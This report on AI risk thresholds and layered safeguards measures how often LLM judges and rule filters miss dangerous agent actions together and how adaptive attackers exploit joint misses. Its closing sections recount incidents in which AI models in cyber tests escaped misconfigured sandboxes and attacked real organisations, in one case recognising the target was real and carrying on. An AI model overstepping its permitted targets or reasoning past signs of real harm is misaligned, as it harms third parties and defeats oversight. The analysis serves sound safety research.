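Many thresholds have no scale on which a developer could set a numerical margin. One of the few numerical cyber thresholds that Jackson and colleagues list comes from the developer Magic. It applies if a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to discover new flaws or break critical infrastructure. With a margin of two, Magic could act when the cost falls fivefold. There is no obvious way to apply the same margin to Microsoft's threshold, which refers to "meaningful uplift" for an attacker.

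In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) suggest building the margin into the wording of the threshold, so that developers act when a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, before the increase becomes "severe". For models that anyone can download, they suggest a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert, because the developer cannot withdraw such a model and users can train it further.

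"Halfway to expert level" is also ambiguous without a scale. If expert level were 32 hours, half would be 16 hours, which is four months from expert level on the recent trend. If the scale were a test score, the remaining gap might take years to close or might disappear with the next model.

Stelling and colleagues also want thresholds to include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores involve judgement and cover only written commitments, so a company may be more careful in practice than its framework requires, although outsiders cannot check unwritten safety margins.

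### An interval that overlaps the threshold

Anthropic has one numerical threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July 2026. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if it is plausible that AI caused the acceleration.

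METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data. They found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Raman and colleagues describe two rules for comparing such an estimate with a threshold. A developer can check whether the mean is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the interval is. Here the two rules give different results, because the mean of 1.9 is below the threshold of 2 but the upper end of 2.8 is above it. Modelling the uncertainty as a lognormal distribution with the width of this interval gives a 37 per cent chance that the true value is above the threshold if the distribution is centred on 1.9, and 56 per cent if it is centred on the interval's midpoint.

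People also interpret the evidence differently. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 in its document for Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish promises a report on where the company stands.

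When an interval overlaps the threshold, Raman and colleagues advise further testing with a larger sample. In the 32-hour example, we estimate that bringing the interval's upper end below 32 hours would take 1.8 times as many tasks if its centre is 16 hours, and nearly six times as many if its centre is 22. This assumes that the interval narrows with the square root of the number of tasks. The new tasks would also have to be long, which makes them expensive to write and time.

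More data would not resolve every doubt about Anthropic's acceleration either. According to Infobae, METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Allowing for such doubts, METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

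Disagreements about a model's capabilities are less dangerous when the warning threshold is set early enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models as of mid-July may plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. If both judgements are correct, the warning came while there was still time to strengthen the safeguards.

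### When a level cannot be ruled out

A developer can also act as if a model were over the threshold until there is good evidence that it isn't. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said Astra was its first model at the Critical level.

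Engineers take the same precaution when they give no credit to an alarm whose reliability is doubtful. It shifts the burden of proof, so a poor test leads to more protection instead of less.

The precaution has a cost. Stronger safeguards take time to build, and restrictions on a model's hacking skills also affect people who want to use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. A simple rule compares this cost, C, with the loss, L, that the safeguards would prevent if the model really were over the threshold. If *q* is the chance that it is over, the safeguards are worth having when:

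q × L > C, or q > C / L

If the loss is ten times the cost, the safeguards are worthwhile when *q* is above 10 per cent. In the 32-hour example, *q* was 7 or 21 per cent depending on where we centred the distribution, so the decision depends on a choice we cannot settle from the data. If the loss is a hundred times the cost, the safeguards are worthwhile at either value, and even at the 1 in 40 chance for GPT-5.6 Sol. Precaution is therefore easiest to defend for the worst harms, because a developer can be badly wrong about *q* and still make the same decision.

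But a developer can almost never rule out a capability completely. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 3,000 attempts without a success to show that a model succeeds less than once in 1,000 tries. If "cannot rule out" meant any chance at all, almost every advanced model would count as Critical, and the level would no longer separate the more dangerous models from the rest. The developer therefore has to decide how small a chance to ignore, which requires estimating the probability.

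Placing a model in a higher class also does little good if the safeguards required there fail too often or fail together. Raman and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that people could get around virtually all existing guardrails, and recommended disregarding guardrails entirely for some thresholds.

### Calculating the risk from the evidence

Jackson and colleagues want developers to estimate the probability of harm directly, because a capability score alone does not show how much damage attackers would do. They propose a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each uncertain quantity has a probability that depends on the quantities linked to it. The developer enters test results, expert opinion and data on real attacks, and the network updates the other probabilities.

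The case study is *phishing*, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. It breaks the effect of AI into parts such as how convincing the messages are, how well they are tailored to each victim, how much of the attack is automated and how many people it reaches. Defences also use AI, so the network has to include them too.

An invented example shows how such a network accounts for a test that may miss a capability. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 models like the new one could run a phishing campaign without help. A test detects this ability in 70 per cent of the models that have it, and gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of those that don't. It therefore finds nothing in 60 of the 200 models that have the ability and in 720 of the 800 that don't. If the test finds nothing in the new model, the chance that it has the ability is 60 in 780, or 7.7 per cent.

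Suppose also that, under the ordinary safeguards, the chance of serious harm in a year is 10 per cent if the model has the ability and 0.1 per cent if it doesn't. The total is:

0.077 × 0.1 + 0.923 × 0.001 = 0.0086

If the developer accepts a risk of at most 0.5 per cent a year, the model needs stronger safeguards even though the test found nothing. A developer who assumed the test result was correct would have calculated a risk of 0.1 per cent and released the model with ordinary safeguards.

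The developer also has to know how attackers would cause the harm. Raman and colleagues recommend *risk scenarios*, which trace the path from a capability to its consequences. Meta's framework, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, starts from a harmful outcome and works back to the capabilities an attacker would need. In one scenario, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find. An analyst can estimate the frequency of each scenario with an event tree and add up the frequencies, as Chambers did with the causes of an overflowing tank.

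Like any calculated failure probability, the total leaves out anything nobody has listed. Raman and colleagues cite advice to start with a limited number of scenarios because a complete list is extremely difficult to write. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A margin on capability can cover some unlisted harms, provided they require the same capability as the listed ones.

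The other main objection is that the probabilities are guesses. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe rest on debatable assumptions and may produce only a very wide range. Capability thresholds avoid adding uncertainty about likelihood to uncertainty about the model. There is also little agreement on how to do the calculation. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus and say that some new AI safety practices may undermine established risk management methods.

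However, a developer who requires a margin of two and leaves out probabilities such as the test's miss rate is still assuming something about how often tests miss a capability. In a network, that assumption is explicit, so other people can challenge it. In the phishing example, if the test misses 60 per cent of dangerous models instead of 30, the chance of serious harm rises from 0.86 to 1.5 per cent a year.

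As with LOPA, the calculation is more reliable for comparing measures. Suppose the developer can either halve the test's miss rate or add safeguards that reduce a dangerous model's chance of causing harm from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If the new test also finds nothing, the chance of serious harm is 0.5 per cent a year. With the old test and the extra safeguards, it is 0.17 per cent. If the original miss rate was really 60 per cent, these chances rise to 0.86 and 0.23 per cent, and the extra safeguards are still the better choice.

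## Measuring whether AI safeguards fail independently

Extra safeguards on the phishing model reduce the risk only if they stop attacks that the existing ones miss. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often this happens for safeguards on *AI agents*, models that can act by themselves, for example by running commands on a computer. An agent could delete a company's database with a single command, so some developers check each action before the agent carries it out.

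Yang tested five layers on 1,119 proposed actions, each labeled with the correct response. A safeguard should block 560 of them. One layer is a set of 174 rules, each of which checks the text of a command for a dangerous pattern. The other four are *judges*, general-purpose language models that read the action and decide whether to allow it. Three judges are versions of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), and the fourth is OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

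| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Product | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The product rule accurately predicts how many dangerous actions the rules and a judge both miss, but the two judges both miss nearly five times as many as it predicts. The judges' common-cause fraction is about 0.46, whereas the engineering checklist for sensors and valves gives at most 0.1.

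The result for the rules is less certain than it looks, because it depends on only seven joint misses. The 95 per cent interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 0.5 to 2.6 per cent. Yang also tried to show statistically that the rules and the judges fail independently, but could establish only that any link between them was too weak to detect in the data.

### How many layers a pair is worth

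Yang expresses these results as a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*. If *n* independent layers each miss a share *g* of dangerous actions, together they miss gⁿ. Solving for *n* gives:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. For the rules and Opus, *g* is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, and *n* is ln(0.0125)/ln(0.119) = 2.1. For the two judges, *g* is 0.105 and *n* is ln(0.052)/ln(0.105) = 1.3, so the second judge counts as about a third of an independent layer.

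The measure can mislead if one layer is much weaker than the other. Yang also tested a list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 86 per cent of the dangerous actions. Even if this list caught nothing that Opus missed, the pair would score about 1.9. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible score beside each result. For the rules and Opus, this minimum is 1.06, so their actual score of 2.1 is good evidence that the two layers miss mostly different actions.

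### Referring an action to a human

The layers can also refer an action to a human, which the table counts as stopping it. This is reasonable if someone reviews the action before it happens, but if nobody does, or if the reviewer approves everything, the referral is a miss.

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more than any other layer. Its miss rate is 1.4 per cent if referrals count as catches and 9.8 per cent if they count as misses. Yang found that this choice changed five conclusions, and counting referrals as catches favoured GPT-5.5 in all five. For example, GPT-5.5 appeared to catch 21 actions that all three Claude models missed, but 8 of those were referrals.

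Yang had no data on human reviewers, so neither count is right for every company. A reviewer is another layer with its own miss rate. If the reviewer stopped half of the referred actions, GPT-5.5 and the reviewer together would miss 5.6 per cent.

### What another layer adds

A developer might expect the most accurate layer to add the most protection. Yang tested this by taking three judges at a time and counting the dangerous actions that all three missed but a further layer caught. There are four ways to choose three of the four judges. Yang added the results together, so one action can count more than once. With referrals counted as misses, the results were:

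| Added layer | Missed by that layer alone | Extra catches |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with an added set for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| List of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and the fourth judge are about equally accurate alone, but adding the rules catches almost four times as many further actions as adding the judge. The extra rules for cloud services make the rule layer more accurate but add no protection overall, because the judges already caught nearly all of the actions those rules catch. A company that tested only the rule layer would have seen misses fall by 20 per cent and might have paid for the improvement.

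By this count, all four judges miss the same 19 of the 560 actions, which makes them worth 1.65 layers. Adding the rules reduces the joint misses to 2.

These figures probably overstate how well the rules work, because Yang's project created both the rules and the test actions. The developers tuned the rules on one of the three collections of test actions and added rules after seeing failures on another. The rules missed about 6 per cent of the dangerous actions in each of those collections but 53 per cent in the third, which covers cloud services and other areas that the rules were not written for. Even a completely independent layer can at best halve the number of attacks that get through if it misses half of them.

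Yang also tried 558 risky commands collected by another team. Every layer missed most of them, and when rules were paired with a judge, their failures were about halfway between independent and completely dependent. Near-independence may therefore be specific to Yang's collections. The link between judges' failures is better established. It appeared again when Yang repeated the test with different model versions, although the miss rates changed a great deal. One version of Sonnet missed 95 of the 560 actions, while an older version missed only 21.

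### Errors that language models share

Other studies have also found correlated errors between language models, on very different tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models the same 1,000 items to judge. If their errors were independent, all nine would be wrong on fewer than one item, but they were all wrong on 51. In about half of these shared mistakes, the models found a contradiction where there was none, so they were biased in the same direction.

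Kohli's models had an average error correlation, ρ, of 0.39, on a scale where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For nine judges, the result is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2. Adding more such judges could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

Effective votes measure how much a developer learns by averaging opinions. The chance that two layers both miss needs a different formula, which Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, gives for layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

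P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The same correlation makes the product rule much more misleading for good layers than for poor ones. With ρ at 0.39, two layers that each miss 10 per cent will both miss 4.5 per cent, which is 4.5 times the product of their miss rates. If each layer misses only 1 per cent, both will miss 0.4 per cent, which is 40 times the product.

Using a second judge from another company reduces shared errors a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels for online shops, found an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. If two judges each miss 10 per cent of cases, these correlations imply that both miss the same case 5.8 per cent of the time when they share a family and 4.1 per cent when they don't, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent. *Agreement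 Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that shared errors remained when researchers changed the model family, the style of prompt or the random seed used in training. Its ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that its errors correlated with the other judges' errors about as strongly as theirs did with each other.

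Forecasts can be even more similar. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is rough because those people answered different questions, and a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

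*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) attributes shared errors partly to things the models have in common, including public training data, safety training and the tools around them. Using a model from another company changes only some of these. If a model that writes software and a model that checks it both learned from the same insecure programs, the first may repeat a flaw that the second fails to flag. Ghanem suggests comparing how often the checker misses the first model's flaws with how often it misses flaws from an unrelated source. If it misses 40 per cent of the first model's flaws and 20 per cent of the unrelated ones, the ratio is 2, whereas independence would give a ratio of 1. Ghanem describes the idea that models which write, defend and attack the same software all fail together as an untested hypothesis.

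Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, that some cases are hard for every layer, may also apply here. Yang estimated that difficulty accounted for 32 to 62 per cent of the link between judges, depending on how difficulty was measured and referrals were counted.

### Whether the link grows with capability

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Two very accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers measured only the agreement beyond what accuracy explains. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

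*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with a different measure: how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. More accurate models did so more often, as did models from the same developer. This is weaker evidence about safeguards, because a judge that only allows or blocks an action can be wrong in just one way about any given action. The relevant measure for such judges is how often both are wrong at once.

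Both papers appeared in 2025, so they do not cover the latest models. If the trend has continued, better judges used together will still miss fewer attacks, but the improvement will be smaller than the product rule predicts. Suppose the miss rate of each of two judges falls from 20 to 10 per cent while their error correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The product of their miss rates falls from 4 to 1 per cent, but the share of attacks that both miss falls only from 8.8 to 5.5 per cent.

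Goel and colleagues worry most about oversight. As models improve, their mistakes become harder for people to spot, and people rely more on other models to catch them, but those models increasingly make the same mistakes.

### Calculations that assume independence

Some designers still multiply the failure rates of separate layers. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes seven layers for government chatbots and estimates that one type of attack would get past four of them 30, 15, 20 and 5 per cent of the time, respectively. The product of these estimates is 0.045 per cent.

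Patil accepts that independence is an ideal case and repeats the calculation with linked failures. At the highest correlation considered, 0.7, this gives a combined miss rate of 8.2 per cent. That is impossible with Patil's own estimates, because human review, the best of the four layers, misses only 5 per cent by itself.

Patil expects the real correlation to be low because the layers examine different features of a conversation. Yang's result for rules and judges partly supports this, but Patil concedes that three of the four layers rely on a similar understanding of meaning. If the four layers were equivalent to only 1.65 independent layers, Yang's figure for judges, the joint miss rate would be about 4 per cent, roughly 90 times the product of their individual miss rates.

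Eslamimehr includes a common cause of failure rather than assuming by default that safeguards fail independently. This common cause limits what extra layers can achieve, as it did for the steel vessel.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven safeguards against attempts to make a language model break its rules. The stack of safeguards missed a larger share of attempts than estimated from the individual safeguards in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. It also wrongly refused 83 per cent of harmless requests, compared with an estimated 60 per cent.

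Most of the seven safeguards had little effect. Without any of them, the main attack succeeded 74 per cent of the time. A harmful-content classifier reduced this to 3 per cent, and one other safeguard reduced it to 65 per cent. The remaining five made no measurable difference on their own, so it would be misleading to describe the system as having seven layers of protection.

The study could not show that the safeguards shared a flaw. When the researchers ran the same attack twice on the unprotected model, it tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation, so their failures may overlap because the model itself answers some requests too readily.

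### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai reason about the conditions that would make each of seven *alignment techniques*, which are ways of building a model so that it does not cause harm, fail. They take this approach because nobody can collect hundreds of AI catastrophes and count which techniques would have prevented them.

Three of the techniques take relatively few resources to add to current training. In *human feedback*, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the behaviour they prefer more common. In *AI feedback*, another model rates the answers according to written principles. In *weak-to-strong* training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.

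The other four differ more from one another. In *debate*, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. *Representation engineering* finds and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. In *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker models can do, and a stronger model learns from the combined result.

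| Condition | Techniques it may defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| The model learns early to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
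| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

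Every condition that may defeat human feedback may also defeat AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, so combining all three might add little protection. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, because the two clearly share only the last condition. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

They also favour Scientist AI and iterated amplification for having the fewest failure modes, but their explanation of the table doesn't fully match it. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, which would give it four failure modes instead of two. They also count extreme capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, though the table lists that failure mode as unclear.

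A table like this can show which techniques might fail for the same reason, but not how likely they are to fail together. Suppose two techniques are vulnerable to the same five conditions, each of which has a 1 per cent chance of arising and, when it does, defeats each technique half the time. If no two conditions arise together, and the techniques fail independently once one has arisen, the probability that both fail is 5 × 0.01 × 0.25, or about 1.3 per cent. Another pair might share only one such condition, but if it has a 20 per cent chance of arising and always defeats both techniques, they fail together 20 per cent of the time.

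The conditions also differ in kind. If a technique is too expensive, developers probably won't use it, so it won't become a layer. Some of the techniques may also not work together, because debate and iterated amplification are designed for models that learn their skills and good behaviour in the same process, whereas most current models learn their skills first. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and expect later evidence to change it.

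### Attackers who look for joint failures

Yang's joint miss rates are averages over fixed sets of actions that nobody adapted to get past the layers. A real attacker can choose which action to try.

If an attacker picked actions at random from a collection like Yang's, each attempt would have a 1.25 per cent chance of getting past both the rules and Opus. The attacker would need about 55 attempts for an even chance of success, but only 13 against the two judges. Once an attempt succeeds, however, the attacker can repeat it, and nearly every repeat will succeed until someone closes the gap. During that time, the average joint miss rate understates the risk.

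Layers that fail independently on average can still all miss the same case, and an attacker needs only one such case. Yang warns that a stack that gave about two layers' worth of protection in tests may give less against someone searching for these cases. Patil cites an experiment by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to 12 published defences got past them more than 90 per cent of the time. The original evaluations of most of those defences had reported failure rates near zero.

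A single layer's miss rate also depends on the attacker's approach. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the classifier missed 3 per cent of one kind of attack and 19 per cent of another, even though the second kind used a thirtieth of the search effort.

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, reaches a more hopeful result for computer networks. In this model, an attacker makes *N* independent attempts against *n* independent layers, each of which fails with probability *p*. The chance of at least one success is:

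L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

With *p* = 0.1, six layers keep this chance at about 1 in 1,000 against a thousand attempts, and nine layers do the same against a million. Each additional layer offsets a tenfold increase in attempts, which would help defenders greatly if AI made attacks cheap and numerous.

The result depends on both kinds of independence. If 1 attempt in 1,000 defeats every layer at once, a thousand attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and adding layers does not reduce that chance. Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that a layer stays broken once they get past it. They would get through ten layers with *p* = 0.1 after about 90 failed attempts on average, compared with about 10 billion attempts if they learned nothing.

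Layers can still hold against attackers who learn from their attempts if the defender notices some of those attempts and repairs whatever the attackers have broken. Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 layers, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break. The chance that anyone gets through is just under 5 per cent if the defender detects 5 per cent of attempts, but someone almost certainly gets through if the defender detects only 2 per cent. The calculation assumes that attackers do not share what they have learned with each other.

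## Testing layers in service and revising the estimate

Lohn's defenders hold out only if they notice which layers have stopped working. On an industrial site, a failed layer can be hard to notice even without an attacker. If the spring in the vessel's relief valve corrodes, the plant runs as usual, and nobody finds out until someone tests the valve or the pressure rises.

### How often to test

Engineers look for hidden faults with *proof tests*. Suppose faults arise in a layer at a rate of λ a year, and the site tests it every τ years and repairs whatever it finds. The chance that the layer has a fault is close to zero just after a test and rises steadily to about λτ just before the next one. A dangerous pressure rise can come at any time in between, so the *p* that matters is the average:

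average p ≈ λτ/2

If λ is 0.02, or one fault in fifty years, yearly tests give a *p* of 0.01, the value originally credited to the vessel's shutdown and relief valve. If a manager tests only every three years to save money, *p* rises to 0.03, although the equipment is the same.

The site also has to allow for the timing of tests when it reads its records. A test comes when a fault has had the longest time to arise, so a layer with an average *p* of 0.01 fails about 2 in 100 yearly tests.

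With two layers, the timing of the tests matters too. If the site tests the shutdown and the relief valve on the same day, both are most likely to be faulty at the same time, just before the next test. The chance that both are faulty averages (λτ)²/3, a third more than the product of their averages, (λτ)²/4. If the site tests one layer halfway between the other's tests, the average falls to 5(λτ)²/24. With the vessel's other inputs as before, the bursts per million years are:

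| Interval between tests | Product rule | Both tested on the same day | Staggered tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Three years | 9.0 | 12.0 | 7.5 |

The target is 10. With tests every three years, the vessel meets the target by the product rule. It misses the target if the site tests both layers on the same day, but meets it if the site staggers the tests.

Staggering the tests helps more when the layers share causes of failure. If the site checks one layer as soon as the other fails a test, a fault that disables both lasts half as long on average. With yearly tests and a common-cause fraction of 0.1, staggering reduces the bursts from about 11 to under 6 per million years.

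### Faults that a test does not find

Suppose the yearly test shows that the relief valve can move but not that it opens at the right pressure, so it misses one fault in ten. Those faults remain until the site replaces the valve after 20 years. They add 0.1 × 0.02 × 20/2 = 0.02 to the average *p*, which becomes 0.029 instead of 0.01. Testing every week would reduce it only to about 0.02. The site would do better to spend the money on one thorough test every few years.

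Testing can also disable a layer. If workers leave a block valve closed after 1 test in 100, and nobody notices until the next test, that adds 0.01 to *p* however often the site tests.

### Revising the estimate by Bayes' rule

Test results should also change the analyst's estimate of *p*. Her doubts about the industry records gave the shutdown and the relief valve a shared *p* of either 0.001 or 0.091, and a mean of 8.3 bursts in a million years. *Bayes' rule* gives the new probability of each value after a result:

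P(value, given the result) = P(value) × P(result, given the value) / P(result)

Of 10,000 sites like hers, the records would apply to 9,000. If each site runs 50 tests, say 25 of each layer, about 8,560 of those 9,000 would have no failures, but only 8 or 9 of the other 1,000 would. So if her site passes all 50 tests, the chance that the records don't apply to it is about 1 in 1,000.

| Test results so far | Chance that the records do not apply | Bursts per million years |
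|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 8.3 |
| 10 successes | 4% | 3.4 |
| 50 successes | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| Failure in the first test | 91% | 75 |
| That failure, then 48 successes | 10% | 8.1 |

A failure is 91 times as likely at a bad site as at a good one, while a success is only slightly more likely at a good site, so it takes 48 successes to offset one failure. Omitting a single failure from a site's records, perhaps because a technician fixed the fault before the official test, can therefore make the estimate far too low.

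The figure of 0.09 depends heavily on the assumption that *p* has only two possible values. By the rule for tests without a failure, 50 successes are consistent with any *p* up to 0.058, and a *p* of 0.058 would mean 34 bursts in a million years. If *p* were 0.02, the site would have a 36 per cent chance of 50 successes, and the vessel would burst 4 times in a million years. If the analyst had initially given 0.02 a 5 per cent chance, and reduced the chance she gave 0.001 by the same amount, she would have ended with 0.18 instead of 0.09. Successful tests are good evidence against the bad value she had in mind, but she should not report the result to two digits.

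### Signs that the original numbers were wrong

A site can learn from failures that occur between tests. Suppose the control system fails twice in the first two years, although the analyst expected one failure in ten years. If her estimate were right, only about 1 site in 57 would see that many failures so soon. A simple way to revise the estimate is to treat it as if it came from one failure in ten years of operation, then add the new experience. This gives three failures in twelve years, or 0.25 a year, which makes bursts two and a half times as frequent as first calculated.

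Near misses also provide evidence long before an accident does. Under the vessel's original credits, the alarm and the shutdown should both fail during a pressure rise once in 10,000 years, leaving only the relief valve. That is a hundred times as often as a burst. If it happens in the first ten years, the credits are probably wrong, because under them the chance of its happening that soon is only one in a thousand.

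| Sign | What to do at once | How to change the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Stop until the failed layers work again, and investigate as if harm had occurred | Count a failure for each layer that failed |
| Layer found disabled | Restore it or stop, and check every similar layer | Count a failure, and assume it dates from soon after the last good test |
| More demands than assumed | Find out what is causing them | Raise the frequency of the initiating event |
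| New component or model version | Test it before relying on it | Return to the estimate from before the old version's tests |

The last row matters especially for AI, where a developer may replace a model within months. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the existing tests had not covered. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

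It helps to decide how to respond to a warning sign before it appears. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

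Without such a rule, people tend to explain warnings away. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

### An isolation layer that was missing

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and gained access to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

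The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to find hidden information by breaking into a simulated network. Anthropic believed the environments, which a contractor called Irregular had set up, had no internet connection, and told the models so. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew.

| Layer | What happened |
|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Missing because of the misconfiguration |
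| Filters and monitoring used on released models | Switched off on purpose, to measure what the model could do |
| Check of the isolation before each run | Not thorough enough to find the open connection |
| Live monitoring of the runs | Did not cover these tests |
| Review of the records afterwards | Generally covered only a sample |
| Prompt | Denied that there was internet access, but set no limits on where to look |
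| Model's own training | Led the model to stop by itself in one run of the six |

Anthropic later wrote that it had been relying largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. In LOPA terms, it had given the isolation a very low *p* when the true value was 1.

The rate of six runs in 141,006, about 1 in 23,500, does not measure how well the isolation worked. Where the connection was open, the isolation failed every time a model tried to use it. Harm was rare because the models seldom looked outside the simulation. Events this rare are easy to miss in a sample. If Anthropic had reviewed a random tenth of the runs, it would have had a 53 per cent chance of missing all six.

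The false belief about the connection also weakened another layer. Because the models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, they at first took real systems for part of the exercise. This mistake explains only some of their behaviour. In all four runs of one incident, the model eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on. In another incident, the model correctly suspected that it was on the internet, then talked itself out of the idea. Anthropic counts this kind of motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, as failures of the models' training. Its tests before release had not shown that the problem was this severe.

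The earliest incident dates from April, and Anthropic found it in late July. The office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This criticism seems fair, since the review began only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed the incidents either.

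A separate incident shows how much monitoring can shorten the delay. On 25 July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, began an exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to OpenAI (2026), models from two companies went beyond the permitted targets. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The models had been going beyond those targets for three days at most, whereas about three months passed before Anthropic found its first incident.

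### One fault at several companies

Irregular also tested models for OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI says a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment gave OpenAI's models internet access too, and that a model mistook a real website for its fictional target because they had the same name. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August, which involved Muse Spark 1.1, according to the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Meta's spokesperson also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (quoted in Willison, 2026).

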